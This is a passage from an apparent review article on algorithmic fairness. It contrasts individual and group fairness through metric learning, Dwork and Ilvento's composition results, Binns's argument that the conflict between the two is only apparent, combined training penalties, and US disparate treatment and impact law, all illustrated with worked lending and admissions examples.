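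*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (2019) proposes building the metric from the judgements of a "human fairness arbiter", who decides how similar people are. The method needs only a limited number of judgements, because it estimates distances from a few representative individuals and generalises to people the arbiter has not seen. This makes a metric easier to build, but two arbiters could still disagree about whether to compare raw credit scores or ranks. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (June 2026) still lists the difficulty of defining suitable metrics as an obstacle to using individual fairness in practice.

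Another response is to do without the metric. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* argues that group criteria can diagnose bias at least as well as Dwork and colleagues' condition. It favors base rate tracking, which requires the difference between the groups' average scores to match the difference between their actual outcome rates. The original lender's average estimates are 0.38 and 0.62, exactly the groups' repayment rates. After reweighing, they are 0.48 and 0.52, so they differ by −0.04 although repayment rates still differ by −0.24. Base rate tracking therefore detects a change that is not visible from an SPD of zero. However, it compares only averages, so it can miss unequal treatment of individuals that cancels out within a group.

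Auditing one model at a time can also miss unfairness in a larger system. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that classifiers that are individually fair on their own may not be fair in combination. Suppose two applicants are at a distance of 0.1, and each of two lenders approves the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.2. Both lenders meet the condition, because the probabilities differ by no more than the distance. If the lenders decide independently, the applicants' chances of getting at least one loan are 0.19 and 0.36, a difference of 0.17, which exceeds the distance.

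The same thing can happen when advertisers compete. Suppose a job advertiser bids for each of two equally qualified people with probability 0.8, but a grocery advertiser, whose bids take priority, bids for the first with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1. The first person sees the job advertisement 40% of the time and the second 72%. Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to choose the advertiser at random first, then run its classifier. If each advertiser is chosen half the time, both people see the job advertisement 40% of the time.

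### Binns's case that the conflict is only apparent

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of measure do not rest on conflicting principles. People usually associate individual fairness with consistency, or treating like cases alike, and group fairness with egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of circumstances beyond their control. But someone has to decide which features make cases alike, and that decision can include egalitarian concerns. For example, an admissions office might judge that an applicant who took an exam in a second language is more able than a native speaker with the same mark.

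An individually fair model bases its predictions about a person on what happened to others with the same features, so Binns also rejects the idea that only individual fairness treats people as individuals. Someone who objects to all such generalisation has reason to object to using a predictive model at all.

According to Binns, the real disagreement is about why groups differ. Each answer has a matching individual measure and a matching group measure:

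| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted similarity metric | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

If a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's admissions test scores by an average of 100 points, it can treat a 1,500 from that group as equivalent to a 1,600 from another. A rejected applicant from the second group with a 1,550 might still complain, but the complaint would be about the college's view of adversity. Statistical parity conflicts with a metric that compares unadjusted scores because the two rest on different assumptions about the world. Two group measures can also conflict, as they did over COMPAS. Its scores could not satisfy both equal false positive rates and equal calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same actual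 outcome rate in every group.

Binns's argument explains the reversal in the loan example well, because the two similarity metrics correspond to the two rows of the table. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) also presents group and individual fairness as complementary, with one measure for protected attributes and another for relevant ones. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* reaches a similar practical conclusion. It favours a common threshold if the data represent all groups fairly, but argues that separate thresholds may be justified if the data are historically biased.

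The mathematical conflict between individual fairness and group parity still holds for any fixed metric under which the groups differ, so an organisation that has chosen its metric cannot always have parity as well. The difference between groups also often has several causes. Suppose the first group's average test score is 200 points lower and adversity accounts for 100 of them. The adjusted metric would add 100 points to that group's scores, but parity would require about 200. The two adjustments match only if adversity explains the whole difference.

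Equal calibration also does little to protect individuals. A lender could assign everyone in the unprivileged group a repayment probability of 0.38, the group's average repayment rate, and use credit scores only for the privileged group. Its estimates would be calibrated in both groups, but it would reject the unprivileged group's 100 high scorers and approve privileged applicants with the same score.

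Binns's lending example combines two causes that need different remedies. Bank clerks may have been more lenient about men's late payments, and women may more often be single parents with unpredictable expenses. In the first case, the records understate women's reliability, so correcting them would improve the predictions. In the second, the risk of default may really be higher, and ignoring it would mean accepting more defaults. Binns acknowledges that such assumptions are hard to establish and open to challenge, and that an organisation may conclude that it should not use a model.

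### Methods that pursue both aims

Dwork and colleagues proposed "fair affirmative action", the first method that combines the two goals. It requires parity between groups and similar treatment of similar people within each group, but relaxes the second requirement for people in different groups. The method matches each person in the disadvantaged group as closely as possible with people in the other group, and gives that person the average treatment of their matches. This prevents the decision-maker from meeting a quota by deliberately choosing poor candidates. Similar people from different groups may still be treated differently, but the average difference depends on how far apart the matches are.

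Most later methods put both goals into the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ_G × group penalty + λ_I × individual penalty

The group penalty might measure the difference in selection rates between groups, and the individual penalty might measure differences in scores between similar people. The developer sets the strength of each penalty. In the loan example, changing these strengths would move the lender between compromises like those in the first table. The formula makes the choice between them explicit, but someone still has to make it. Benítez-Peña and colleagues found little guidance on how to choose the strengths in practice.

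The review lists 15 methods, including LFR. It compares their designs, datasets and computing requirements but not their accuracy and fairness, which makes them hard to rank. Just over half of the works it covers have public code, and most of the experiments use Adult, COMPAS or German Credit. Running times vary widely. FairShap, which weights training examples by their contribution to fairness, took between 0.03 and 453 seconds in its benchmarks, while an adversarial method called GIFair took 30 to 45 minutes on Adult. FairShap does not explicitly enforce similar treatment of similar people, so its inclusion in the review does not mean it would pass an audit of individual fairness.

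In the audits described earlier, SenSR and the logistic regression that Xue and colleagues selected passed and also narrowed the group gaps. Both methods reduce the influence of protected attributes or of features that reveal them, which can improve both individual and group fairness. Neither closed the gaps completely, as one would expect if part of each gap came from features that the metric treats as relevant.

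### US law on using group membership

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. The reweighed lender risks a disparate treatment claim because its decisions depend directly on group membership, while the original lender's large gap could lead to a disparate impact claim.

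The rules are especially strict in hiring. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also allows disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, but a presidential order cannot repeal a statute. Using group membership only during training avoids an explicit group-specific cut-off, though that alone does not make a method lawful.
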